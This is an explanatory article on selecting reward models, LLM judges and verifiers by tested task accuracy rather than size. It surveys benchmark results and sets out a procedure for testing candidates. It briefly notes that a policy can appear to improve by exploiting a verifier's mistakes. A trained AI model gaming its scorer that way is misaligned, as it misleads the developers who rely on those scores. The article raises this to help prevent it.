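# Choosing reward and verifier models by task performance rather than size

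## What reward models, judges and verifiers do, and why size became the shortcut

Reward models, judges and verifiers are models that score a language model's answers. During post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver, the scores determine which answers the model learns to produce more often. After training, they can determine which of several candidate answers a user receives. Human graders are too slow and expensive for either job, since a training run goes through thousands of batches of answers and every answer needs a score before the next update.

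The language model that produces the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. For a language model, the prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and the reward is the number the scoring model returns. The quality of these scores limits how good the policy can become, so developers often choose the largest scoring model they can afford. How far this choice is justified depends on what scoring models do and what makes one better than another.

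### Three kinds of scoring model

A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Developers usually make one from an existing language model by adding a small linear layer that outputs a score, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to preferences. If r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, the probability that people prefer a to b is

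P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training minimises the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

When the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, the model assigns that preference a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a one-point gap in the wrong direction gives 1.31. The probability and the loss depend only on the gap, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

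A judge is a language model that assesses answers by generating a verdict, with or without written reasoning before it. Its prompt contains instructions, the question, and either one answer to grade or two to compare. In a widely copied prompt that Lambert reprints, the judge is instructed to give a short explanation, then output A, B or a tie, and not to favour the longer answer or the one that comes first. A general chat model can act as a judge without any preference training. A judge is slower than a reward model because it generates its reasoning one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, while a reward model produces its score in one pass over the text.

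A verifier, in the narrow sense, decides whether an answer is correct or meets some criterion. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and grouped verifiers by what they compare an answer with. Answer checkers extract the final result and match it against a key. Execution-based checkers execute the answer, for instance by running a program against its tests. Model-based verifiers are language models, which are useful where fixed rules are brittle. For example, a string comparison can reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

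Some model-based verifiers have no answer key. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this harder case, in which a general-purpose model takes a problem and a proposed answer, reasons about them, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". *CompassVerifier* (2025) similarly distinguishes objective judgement against a known answer from subjective judgement without one. A verifier with a key mostly has to recognise whether two expressions are equivalent, but a verifier without one may have to solve the problem itself, so one would expect size to matter more. Because reward models, judges and verifiers all play the same role in a system, "verifier" is also used as a general word for any of them.

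Many tasks have no single correct answer. For these, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes how a judge checks each criterion and the reward is the weighted sum of the results. For example, a rubric for a health question might give three points for naming the likely cause, two for saying when to see a doctor and one for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns four points out of six, or 0.67 when scaled to a maximum of 1.

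### Selecting answers and training on scores

In best-of-N sampling, the simplest use of a verifier, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Filtering instead discards every answer that scores below a threshold. Neither method changes the policy's weights, so a verifier's mistake affects only one output. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the answers that are kept, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. Lu and colleagues use the same term for drawing answers until the verifier accepts one, with no training afterwards.

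In reinforcement learning, the policy samples answers, the verifier scores them, and an update to the policy makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. The answers in each round are called on-policy because they come from the model being trained rather than from a fixed dataset. Three methods recur in the experiments on verifier size.

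Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward, and its sign determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely. PPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move an answer's probability far from what it was when the answer was sampled.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) omits the value function, which is typically a network as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

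Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. It doesn't use a reward model during training, and the pairs usually come from a fixed dataset. In online DPO, the current policy generates new pairs during training and a verifier picks the better answer in each, so the verifier only has to rank the two answers, without measuring how much better one is.

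A small GRPO example shows how a verifier's scores change the policy. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the policy's four answers are 408, 408, 398 and 418. A correct verifier gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update raises the probability of the first two answers and lowers that of the other two. If the verifier wrongly rejects the second answer, perhaps because of its formatting, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The update then penalizes the second answer, which is correct, as strongly as the two wrong ones.

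If all four rewards are equal, each equals the group mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero and the formula is undefined. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the objective then has zero gradient for any policy parameters. The only gradient that can remain comes from a separate penalty, which some developers add to keep the policy close to its starting point. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such cases "zero-variance prompts".

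A group of answers can get equal rewards because the policy got them all right or all wrong, and Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a correct verifier. It can also get equal rewards because the verifier fails to tell good answers from bad ones. So it matters both how often a verifier's scores are right and how widely they spread over the answers a given policy is likely to produce, which is called reward variance.

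### Parameter count, static accuracy and downstream gain

A "stronger" verifier can mean one that scores higher on any of three quantities, and the case for choosing by size depends on treating those quantities as the same.

Parameter count is the number of learned weights in a model. A dense model uses all its weights on every token, so a single count describes its size. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only some of its parts, so it has both a total count and an active count. A model with 100 billion total parameters and 10 billion active per token needs memory for all 100 billion, but does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 10 billion. It needs more memory than a dense model with 30 billion parameters but does less arithmetic per token, so there is no general answer to which of the two is larger.

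Static accuracy is how often a verifier agrees with reference labels on a fixed set of answers. For reward models, it is usually the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the right order, as in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable. Guessing scores 50% on pairs but only 25% on most of *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where the model must pick the one good answer out of four. Razin and colleagues also caution that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when its prompts and answers differ substantially from those in the training run.

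Downstream gain is how much the policy improves when the verifier's scores are used to select its answers or train it. Measuring it requires a reference evaluator, a separate model or human panel that plays no part in the training. If the verifier also did this evaluation, the policy could appear to improve by exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

When used for filtering, a verifier with lower static accuracy can bring a larger downstream gain. Suppose a policy answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. A verifier that accepts every answer agrees with the reference labels 80% of the time but brings no gain. A second verifier accepts three quarters of the correct answers and rejects three quarters of the wrong ones, so its static accuracy is only 75%. However, it accepts 60 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, so 92% of the answers it accepts are correct.

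### The argument for choosing by size

The habit of buying the largest verifier has a respectable argument behind it, with three premises:

1. Larger models solve more problems.
2. A model that can solve a problem can check answers to it.
3. A better checker trains a better policy.

The premise that larger models are better at solving problems has broad support. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science questions, and found that problem-solving accuracy generally rose with model size.

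The second is plausible because one way to check an answer is to work the problem again and compare. A similar argument applies to reward models, which inherit much of their base model's ability. Malik and colleagues found that their larger reward models scored higher on their benchmark, and considered this unsurprising because the base models were stronger. *EvoLM* (2026) similarly describes the conventional trade-off, in which larger judges are more accurate but use more compute. But solving and checking are different tasks. A model that makes a certain mistake when it solves a problem may well accept the same mistake in someone else's answer.

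The reasoning behind the third premise is that training moves the policy towards whatever the verifier rewards, so fewer wrong rewards should teach it fewer mistakes. Yet Razin and colleagues point to several earlier experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger policies. One possible reason, suggested by the GRPO group with four equal rewards, is that a verifier can rank answers correctly but give them rewards too close together for the policy to learn quickly.

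Even if all three premises hold on average, the conclusion is weaker than any of them. Suppose each link is a correlation of 0.7, which would be strong for this field, and size affects downstream gain only through this chain. In a simple linear model, size and gain would then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Each premise is an empirical claim that needs its own test.

People probably use size as a shortcut as much for convenience as for logical reasons. A model's parameter count is often part of its name and is easy to look up. Measuring static accuracy requires a set of labelled answers, and measuring downstream gain requires a selection experiment or a training run. Reliable labels are scarce in rubric-based training, and Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that existing systems rely mainly on proprietary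 models or large judges to maintain judgement quality.

### Why the choice matters for cost

An oversized verifier wastes a lot of compute because it runs on every sampled answer, and with a rubric it often runs once per criterion. The science rubrics in one of the test sets that Xie and colleagues built have 7.52 criteria per question on average. A training step with 64 prompts and eight answers to each produces 512 answers. A reward model scores them in 512 passes, while at that average a judge that takes the criteria one at a time needs about 3,850 calls. Over 500 steps, the judge makes about 1.9 million calls, and each one processes the prompt and the full answer again unless the system can reuse that part of the computation.

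The compute a judge needs per token grows roughly in proportion to its number of active parameters, so moving from a dense judge with 7 billion parameters to one with 70 billion multiplies the compute for scoring by about ten. Written reasoning before each verdict adds more. The policy update also has to wait for the scores, unless the developers overlap judging with training, so a slow judge can leave expensive hardware idle. With best-of-N, scoring continues for as long as the system is in use, because every user's question brings N more answers to score.

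Proprietary judges also make experiments harder to reproduce, since, as Xie and colleagues point out, repeating one exactly depends on the provider keeping the same version of the model available. Pressures like these have led several groups to train small verifiers on the verdicts of large ones, as *CompassVerifier* notes. But saving money on the verifier can cost more overall, because a bad one wastes the whole budget for training the policy, which may be far larger than the bill for judging.

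## How well size predicts accuracy on fixed judging tests

Among verifiers from one model family trained the same way, larger ones usually score higher on a fixed test. Size predicts scores much less well across families and release dates, and a judge with 27 billion parameters can beat one with 1.7 trillion. Most developers choose among models from several families, so size will be a less reliable guide for them than single-family results suggest.

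### Sizes within one family

Malik and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in which the training data stayed the same and the size of the base model changed. They scored the results on their own benchmark, RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts. About 70% of these are previously unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots, which makes it unlikely that a reward model met them in training. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. There are six domains:

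- Factuality (475 prompts): the bad answers contain hallucinations or other factual errors.
- Precise instruction following (160): the bad answers break a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u".
- Maths (183): the bad answers reach a wrong result.
- Safety (450): the model has to prefer the right choice between complying and refusing.
- Focus (495): the bad answers drift off the question.
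- Ties (102): several answers are right, as when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. The model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it does better if the gap between right and wrong is wider than the spread among the right answers.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

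Malik and colleagues built reward models from two versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model family. These were Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own chat version, and Tulu 3 SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from the same base. Both come in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). The team trained all four reward models below on the same mix of about 350,000 preference pairs.

| RewardBench 2 score (%) | Llama Instruct 8B | Llama Instruct 70B | Tulu SFT 8B | Tulu SFT 70B |
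|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 | 81.3 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 44.4 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 36.9 |
| Maths | 61.7 | 69.9 | 57.9 | 67.8 |
| Safety | 89.6 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
| Focus | 90.7 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| Ties | 76.4 | 88.3 | 60.6 | 83.1 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.1 | 68.2 | 72.2 |

The 70B models have nearly nine times as many parameters as the 8B models, and their average scores were 3.3 points higher in one pair and 4.0 in the other. Both 70B models scored higher in factuality, maths and ties, and lower in the other three domains. The drops in instruction following are three or four prompts and could be chance, but the Tulu model's drop in Focus is about 55 prompts. Much of the average gain comes from the small Ties set. Without it, the 70B models lead by only 1.5 and 0.3 points. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the 70B models, since Malik and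 colleagues did most of their tuning at 8B and ran only the best settings at 70B. Even so, a developer who needs a reward model to keep answers on topic would have gained nothing from using the larger one.

Accuracy rose more with size in a family of judges that reason in writing. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such judges from Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 Instruct models at 7B, 14B and 32B. The judges first learned to imitate reasoning that stronger models had written about pairs of answers. They were then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for picking the preferred answer and −1 for picking the other. The prompt instructs the judge to classify each question as either chat or maths and coding. The judge writes a rubric for a chat question and applies it to both answers, while for a maths or coding question it solves the problem itself before comparing them.

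Averaged over three benchmarks, the trained judges scored 73.9% at 7B, 77.8% at 14B and 81.2% at 32B. The larger models also improved more over their starting scores. Chen and colleagues fit a straight line to these gains and extend it to 3B and 72B, but the line rests on only three points. A second series, built from Qwen models already trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1, scored 69.2%, 79.6% and 81.5%. Most of that improvement came between 7B and 14B, which doesn't fit a straight line well.

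Older reward models don't always follow the trend. In the same comparison, the 20B InternLM2 reward model averaged 73.6% and the 7B version 73.9%. Chen and colleagues also cite the Skywork reward models, where an 8B model beat a 27B one, but the 8B model is based on Llama and the 27B model on Google's Gemma, so the pair is weak evidence about the effect of size. Written reasoning may partly explain the difference between the two kinds of verifier. A judge that solves the problem first can use more of its base model's ability than a reward model that has to produce a number in a single pass.

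### Different families and release dates

The advantage of size is hard to see in the public RewardBench 2 ranking, which mixes model families. The best 70B reward model scored 76.5%, and three 8B models scored between 72.8% and 73.9%. All three beat several frontier models from spring 2025 that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges: GPT-4.1 (72.3%), Claude Sonnet 4 (71.2%), a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.7%) and GPT-4o (64.9%). The top score, 77.2%, went to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

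The frontier models struggled partly because of the format. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with each judge, asking it either to pick the best of four answers or to rate each from 1 to 10, and kept the better result. With ratings, the judges often gave several answers the same number, and a tie for first place earns only part of a point. Reward models rarely have this problem because their scores are continuous. Newer frontier models would probably do better, but the ranking shows that a large general model can score lower than a small one trained for the task.

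Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of sizes in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 judges, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, choose the better answer in each of 11,765 held-out pairs from 17 public datasets. The labels come from human preferences, the preferences of other AI models, or benchmarks with defined right answers. The judges had no training for the task beyond what their developers gave them. The table shows about half of the judges.

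| Judge | Total parameters | Agreement with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8B | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 63.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 66.7 |
| Mistral Small | 24B | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 70.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 32B | 65.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B | 69.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7T | 69.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 72.7 |

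Across all 21 judges, the Spearman rank correlation between total parameters and accuracy is 0.69, where 1 means that sorting the judges by size also sorts them by accuracy and 0 means the two orderings are unrelated. Among the 15 judges with at least 24 billion parameters, the correlation is only 0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Both figures were calculated for this reference from the published scores. The 0.19 also depends on Kimi K3, the largest and most accurate judge. Without it, the correlation among the remaining 14 is zero.

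The test could hide a real effect of size. Many of the labels are matters of taste, and no judge can agree with all of them, so the best judges' scores are close together near the top. Cao and colleagues also kept only pairs on which Qwen3.5-27B's judgements were stable, which may inflate that model's score.

Counting total parameters is also a problem because many of the largest judges are mixture-of-experts models. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the dense 27B judge beats both the 122B version, which has 10 billion active parameters, and the 397B version, which has 17 billion. Accuracy rises with active parameters across all seven Qwen3.5 judges. However, a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, scored 69.2%, above both large Qwen models. Active parameters are therefore a better guide than total parameters within the Qwen3.5 family, but not a reliable one across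 families.

Some of the accuracy that people attribute to a model's size is due to its release date. Gemma 3 27B scored 67.2% and its successor, Gemma 4 31B, scored 71.6%, a gain of 4.4 points with only 15% more parameters. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.8 points higher than Qwen3.5-27B, which is the same size.

The relation between size and accuracy is also loose when judges have a reference answer to compare with. *JUDGE'S VERDICT* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers from systems that look up documents before they respond. Three trained annotators scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the reference, and the judges did the same. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first test, which required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score.

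Correlation alone can't reveal a judge that is consistently too harsh, because subtracting a constant from every score leaves it unchanged. The next step therefore used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give the same score, corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Pairs of human annotators reached an average kappa of 0.801. Han and colleagues put a judge in the top tier if its kappa with the annotators was no more than one standard deviation below that average. Twenty-seven judges qualified.

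Within a model family, kappa mostly rises with size and then levels off. Llama 3.1 reached 0.730 at 8B, 0.798 at 70B and 0.790 at 405B, while Qwen 2.5 reached 0.532 at 7B, 0.753 at 32B and 0.785 at 72B. Size does not reliably predict rank between families. Gemma 3 27B (0.812) beat Llama 3.1 405B, and Qwen3-4B (0.749) beat GPT-4o (0.728) and OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model (0.720). Qwen3-4B also beat the larger Qwen3-14B (0.705) in its own family, though it narrowly missed the top tier.

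### What else moves accuracy

The base model's stage of post-training can matter more than its size. When Malik and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B before any post-training, it scored 64.9% on RewardBench 2. Starting from the Instruct version of the same model raised the score to 72.8%, a gain of 7.9 points, compared with 3.3 from moving up to 70B.

The choice of preference data had effects of a similar size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 69.4% when trained on the Tulu data, 70.5% on the Skywork data, and 72.8% on both. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 63.7% and 64.5% with the datasets used separately and 73.3% with them combined, slightly above the 70B model that started from Tulu. The Tulu data helped most with factuality, and the Skywork data helped most with safety and focus.

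*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) took the data much further, with 26 million curated preference pairs for reward models between 0.6B and 8B. In one of its comparisons, the reward models built on Qwen3 rose steadily with size:

| Base model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.5 |

Changing the base from Qwen3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B added 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.4 points from making Qwen3 thirteen times larger. An earlier Skywork reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 58.7%, so the newer training recipe added almost 24 points at the same size and within the same family. Even the 0.6B model in the new series beat the old 8B one.

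A base model's strength in a domain carries over to the reward model built on it. Qwen 2.5 models are good at maths for their size, and the reward model built on the 7B version scored 71.6% on the maths prompts of RewardBench 2, compared with 69.9% and 67.8% for the two 70B reward models. Its lead over the better 70B model is only about three prompts out of 183, so it is safer to treat them as equal. Its lead of about ten points over the Llama model of similar size is too large to be luck. For a maths project, the base model's record in maths would have been a better guide than its parameter count.

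Training can also turn a general model into a better judge. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained judges at 2B, 4B and 8B in three stages. The models first learned to write judgements that follow a given rubric. They then learned, through DPO, to prefer judgements unaffected by the order, length and formatting of the answers. Finally, GRPO rewarded them for reaching the same conclusion whether they graded answers one at a time or in pairs.

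On a test set with human labels, this raised the 8B judge's agreement from 69.6% to 76.8%. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B reached 72.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 64.8%. On a second test, the 72B model scored slightly higher than the 8B judge, at 79.6% against 78.8%. Yang and colleagues report a larger lead for their judge on a third test, but they built that test with the same process as their training data, so that result deserves less weight. Size did not reliably predict accuracy even within their series, where the 2B judge beat the 4B one on the human-labelled test (71.5% to 69.3%) but scored lower on the second (71.2% to 75.1%).

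These comparisons set trained small judges against untrained large ones. Cao and colleagues ran a fairer test by training several sizes on the same labels. Before training, Qwen3.5-27B led Qwen3.5-4B by 7.0 points. After fine-tuning on about 35,000 labelled pairs from the same 17 datasets, the 4B judge reached 72.9%, the 9B judge 73.5% and the 27B judge 75.7%. Larger judges still scored higher, but the 27B judge's lead over the 4B judge shrank to 2.7 points. The 4B judge also caught up with the untrained Kimi K3, which is 700 times its size.

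Cao and colleagues partly explain why a few thousand labels can improve a judge's accuracy when billions of extra parameters don't. They had judges compare the same answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity, specificity and factual accuracy. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities on which both gave a stable verdict. Many disagreements therefore seem to be about how much each quality should count. A judge can learn from labels, but not from extra parameters, whether the people who wrote the labels prefer short answers. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons fixed and learned only new weights for the 87 qualities, average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved.

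This explanation has limits. Pairs of judges that disagreed overall agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct. Judges reach different assessments of these qualities, and a more capable model can help here.

Training for one kind of judging can fail to transfer to another. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested five specialised models on custom criteria, such as whether an answer could harm a company's brand. On average, all five did worse than an ordinary Qwen2.5 7B with a basic prompt. This is unsurprising for four of them, which were safety filters with fixed categories. The fifth, Prometheus 2, was built for custom criteria, but Biskupski and Kleber suggest that it did poorly because it had not been trained on the yes-or-no format.

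### Where the size floor lies

The smallest general models fail as judges for reasons that have little to do with how hard the questions are. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B chose the second answer about 80% of the time when comparing individual qualities, even after the answers were swapped, so their verdicts depended mostly on order. They gave the same result in both orders only 17% and 11% of the time, respectively, compared with 27% to 64% for the other 19 judges. The 0.8B model's overall accuracy was 47.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because verdicts that a program couldn't read counted as errors.

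Small judges do much better when they only have to compare a result with a key. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 judges between 0.6B and 14B on eight datasets of maths, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct. It did this once with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and once with room to reason. Every combination of judge and limit covered 64,824 judgements. The Qwen3 family shows how quickly the gains shrink:

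| Judge | One-word verdict (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5 | 87.9 |

When each model uses its better setting, tripling the parameters from 0.6B adds almost 10 points of accuracy, while more than tripling them from 4B adds less than 2. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 88.2%, 1.3 points behind the best judge in the study, the 14B Phi-4. These percentages somewhat overstate how well all the judges tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, because most of the solutions in at least some datasets were correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two models that wrote the solutions got 95% and 82% right, so a judge that accepted every solution would have scored about 89%.

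A good result on this task is also weak evidence of skill at open-ended judging. Laddha and colleagues had the same judges rate conversations from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with those of two much larger models. Phi-4 fell from first place to ninth, with a rank correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, which has the same number of parameters but more training in reasoning, came first with 0.57.

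Judging long, open-ended texts seems to require larger models. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5. The speeches average about 600 words, and 15 people had rated each one. Models below 7B consistently did worse, with a marked jump in performance at about that size. Above that size, whether larger models do better depends on how one measures agreement with the human ratings. Qwen 7B and 14B had a higher kappa than GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than Llama 3.1 70B. But larger models generally had a higher rank correlation with the average human rating, and the 70B Llama scored above the 8B on this measure.

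The two measures differ because the stronger judges ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores throughout, which lowers kappa. A developer who wants to keep every answer rated 4 or above might do better with the 8B model, while one who only needs a ranking might do better with the 70B model.

Biskupski and Kleber set the highest minimum size in these studies, concluding that reliable judges mostly have at least 32 billion parameters, with a few smaller exceptions such as Qwen2.5 14B. They tested 37 general models with five prompts on 534 examples, which covered harmful content, leaked personal information, successful jailbreaks and factual accuracy. The first stage eliminated almost every model up to 1.5B because it couldn't reliably put its verdict in the requested format. Most of the others up to 8B then failed on accuracy, even though the threshold for small models was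 lower. GPT-4o scored highest, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96.

However, the evidence for a 32B minimum is weak. Eight open models reached the final stage, and five were smaller than 32B. Of the five open models at or above 32B, three reached the final stage, one missed the accuracy threshold and one was too slow. A minimum between 7B and 14B would fit these results about as well. A single annotator also wrote all the labels, and some categories had as few as 34 examples.

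Large and small judges differed more clearly in how they handled prompts. Models of 32B and above did best with a long prompt that walked them through the reasoning. Most smaller ones did better with a plain question or a short list of criteria, and on the jailbreak examples the long prompt led several of them to break the output format. Sternlicht and colleagues likewise found that asking for a justification helped most large judges slightly and made some small ones worse. Comparing candidates with one shared prompt, especially one written for a large model, can therefore exaggerate the effect of size.

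Untrained judges need to be larger for more demanding tasks. They need around 2B to 4B parameters to check short answers against a key, and around 7B to rate long arguments. In tests by Han and colleagues, where judges had to give partial credit as consistently as trained annotators, no open model below 12B reached the top tier. Models trained specifically to judge can work at smaller sizes, as the 0.6B Skywork reward model and the 2B FairJudge did. From around 30B, size no longer predicts which of two general-purpose judges from different families is more accurate. A developer can reasonably use parameter count to discard the smallest untrained candidates, but has to test the rest to choose among them.

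## Testing candidate verifiers on the target task

The best verifier for one task can be a poor choice for another. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, gave verifiers pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and counted how often each verifier picked the correct one. On competition maths, Claude 3.5 was right 86% of the time and OffsetBias, an 8B reward model, was right 68% of the time. On programming tasks, OffsetBias scored 74% and Claude 3.5 scored 54%, barely better than guessing. Claude 3.5 had the higher average over five benchmarks (68% to 64%), so a developer who used the average to choose a verifier for training a coding model would have picked the worse one for programming.

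A developer can find out which candidate suits a task by building a test in five steps:

1. Fix the verifier's use, the prompts and the output format.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the policy.
3. Label the answers.
4. Run every candidate at its best settings.
5. Compare the candidates on the same items, with a score that matches the use.

### Prompts and answers

The first step is to decide how the verifier will be used, because that determines which mistakes matter. Best-of-N only needs the verifier to rank a good answer first, while GRPO needs scores that separate the answers in a group. The test should also use the same output format as the final system, because a judge may be worse at giving yes-or-no verdicts on rubric criteria than at comparing two whole answers.

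The prompts used to test a verifier should resemble those the policy will get. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the preference labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect verifiers. When they used best-of-N on maths prompts, a verifier's accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the quality of the selected answers, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for its accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts. This pattern disappeared when they trained policies with PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the answers to others.

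Answers from a single policy are harder to tell apart than answers from a mix of strong and weak models. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. In the first set, six models of very different strength each wrote one answer per question. In the second, one model wrote all six. Thirteen judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs in the first set and 25% in the second, and GPT-5's chat model did so on 14% and 44%. A test with answers from many models can therefore make every candidate look more reliable than it will be in use. However, Wen and colleagues found that sampling from the exact policy did not consistently make a test more predictive.

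One way to collect the answers is to follow Frick and colleagues, who sampled 32 answers per prompt from one model and labelled each with the benchmark's own checker. They discarded prompts that the model always got right or always got wrong, since no verifier could pick a better answer there. They also dropped most prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, partly because a rare correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess.

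This filtering makes ranking candidates more efficient, but it also removes cases that matter in training. If all of the policy's answers to a hard prompt are wrong and the verifier accepts one, GRPO will reward a wrong answer. A second, unfiltered sample of prompts is therefore worth keeping to estimate how often each candidate makes such errors.

More answers per prompt make the test somewhat more informative. With the total number of answers fixed, Wen and colleagues generally got better predictions from adding answers per prompt than from adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. When they instead fixed the number of comparisons annotators made, extra answers helped predict best-of-N results but made little difference for PPO. Labelling 16 or 32 answers per prompt takes little effort if a program can do it, but four or five are probably enough if people have to.

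### What each source of labels can hide

Exact checks, such as unit tests and answer keys, are easy to run and consistent, but they can be wrong. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss edge cases and that maths checkers often accept only some of the valid answers. Scored against these checks, a candidate verifier will look too strict if it catches a bug the tests missed, and too lenient if it accepts a valid answer in an unusual form. Checking only the final result also misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

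Experts can assess answers that no program can check, but a single expert's label doesn't show how much experts disagree. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level annotators compare pairs of answers to 50 questions. Each pair was shown in both orders, with different people seeing each order. The two verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from different models and on 33.2% when they came from the same model. Each comparison took about seven minutes in the first case and ten in the second. Collecting several ratings per item therefore takes a lot of expert time, but without them evaluators can't know what score a good verifier could reach.

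Averaging several human ratings creates a smaller problem, because the way the averages are rounded can change how accurate a judge appears. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 5,003 rubric judgements from seven benchmarks. In one set of essays by English learners, 47% of the average ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels. One judge seemed to rate the essays almost half a level too low when these averages were rounded up, but its average was almost exactly right when they were rounded down.

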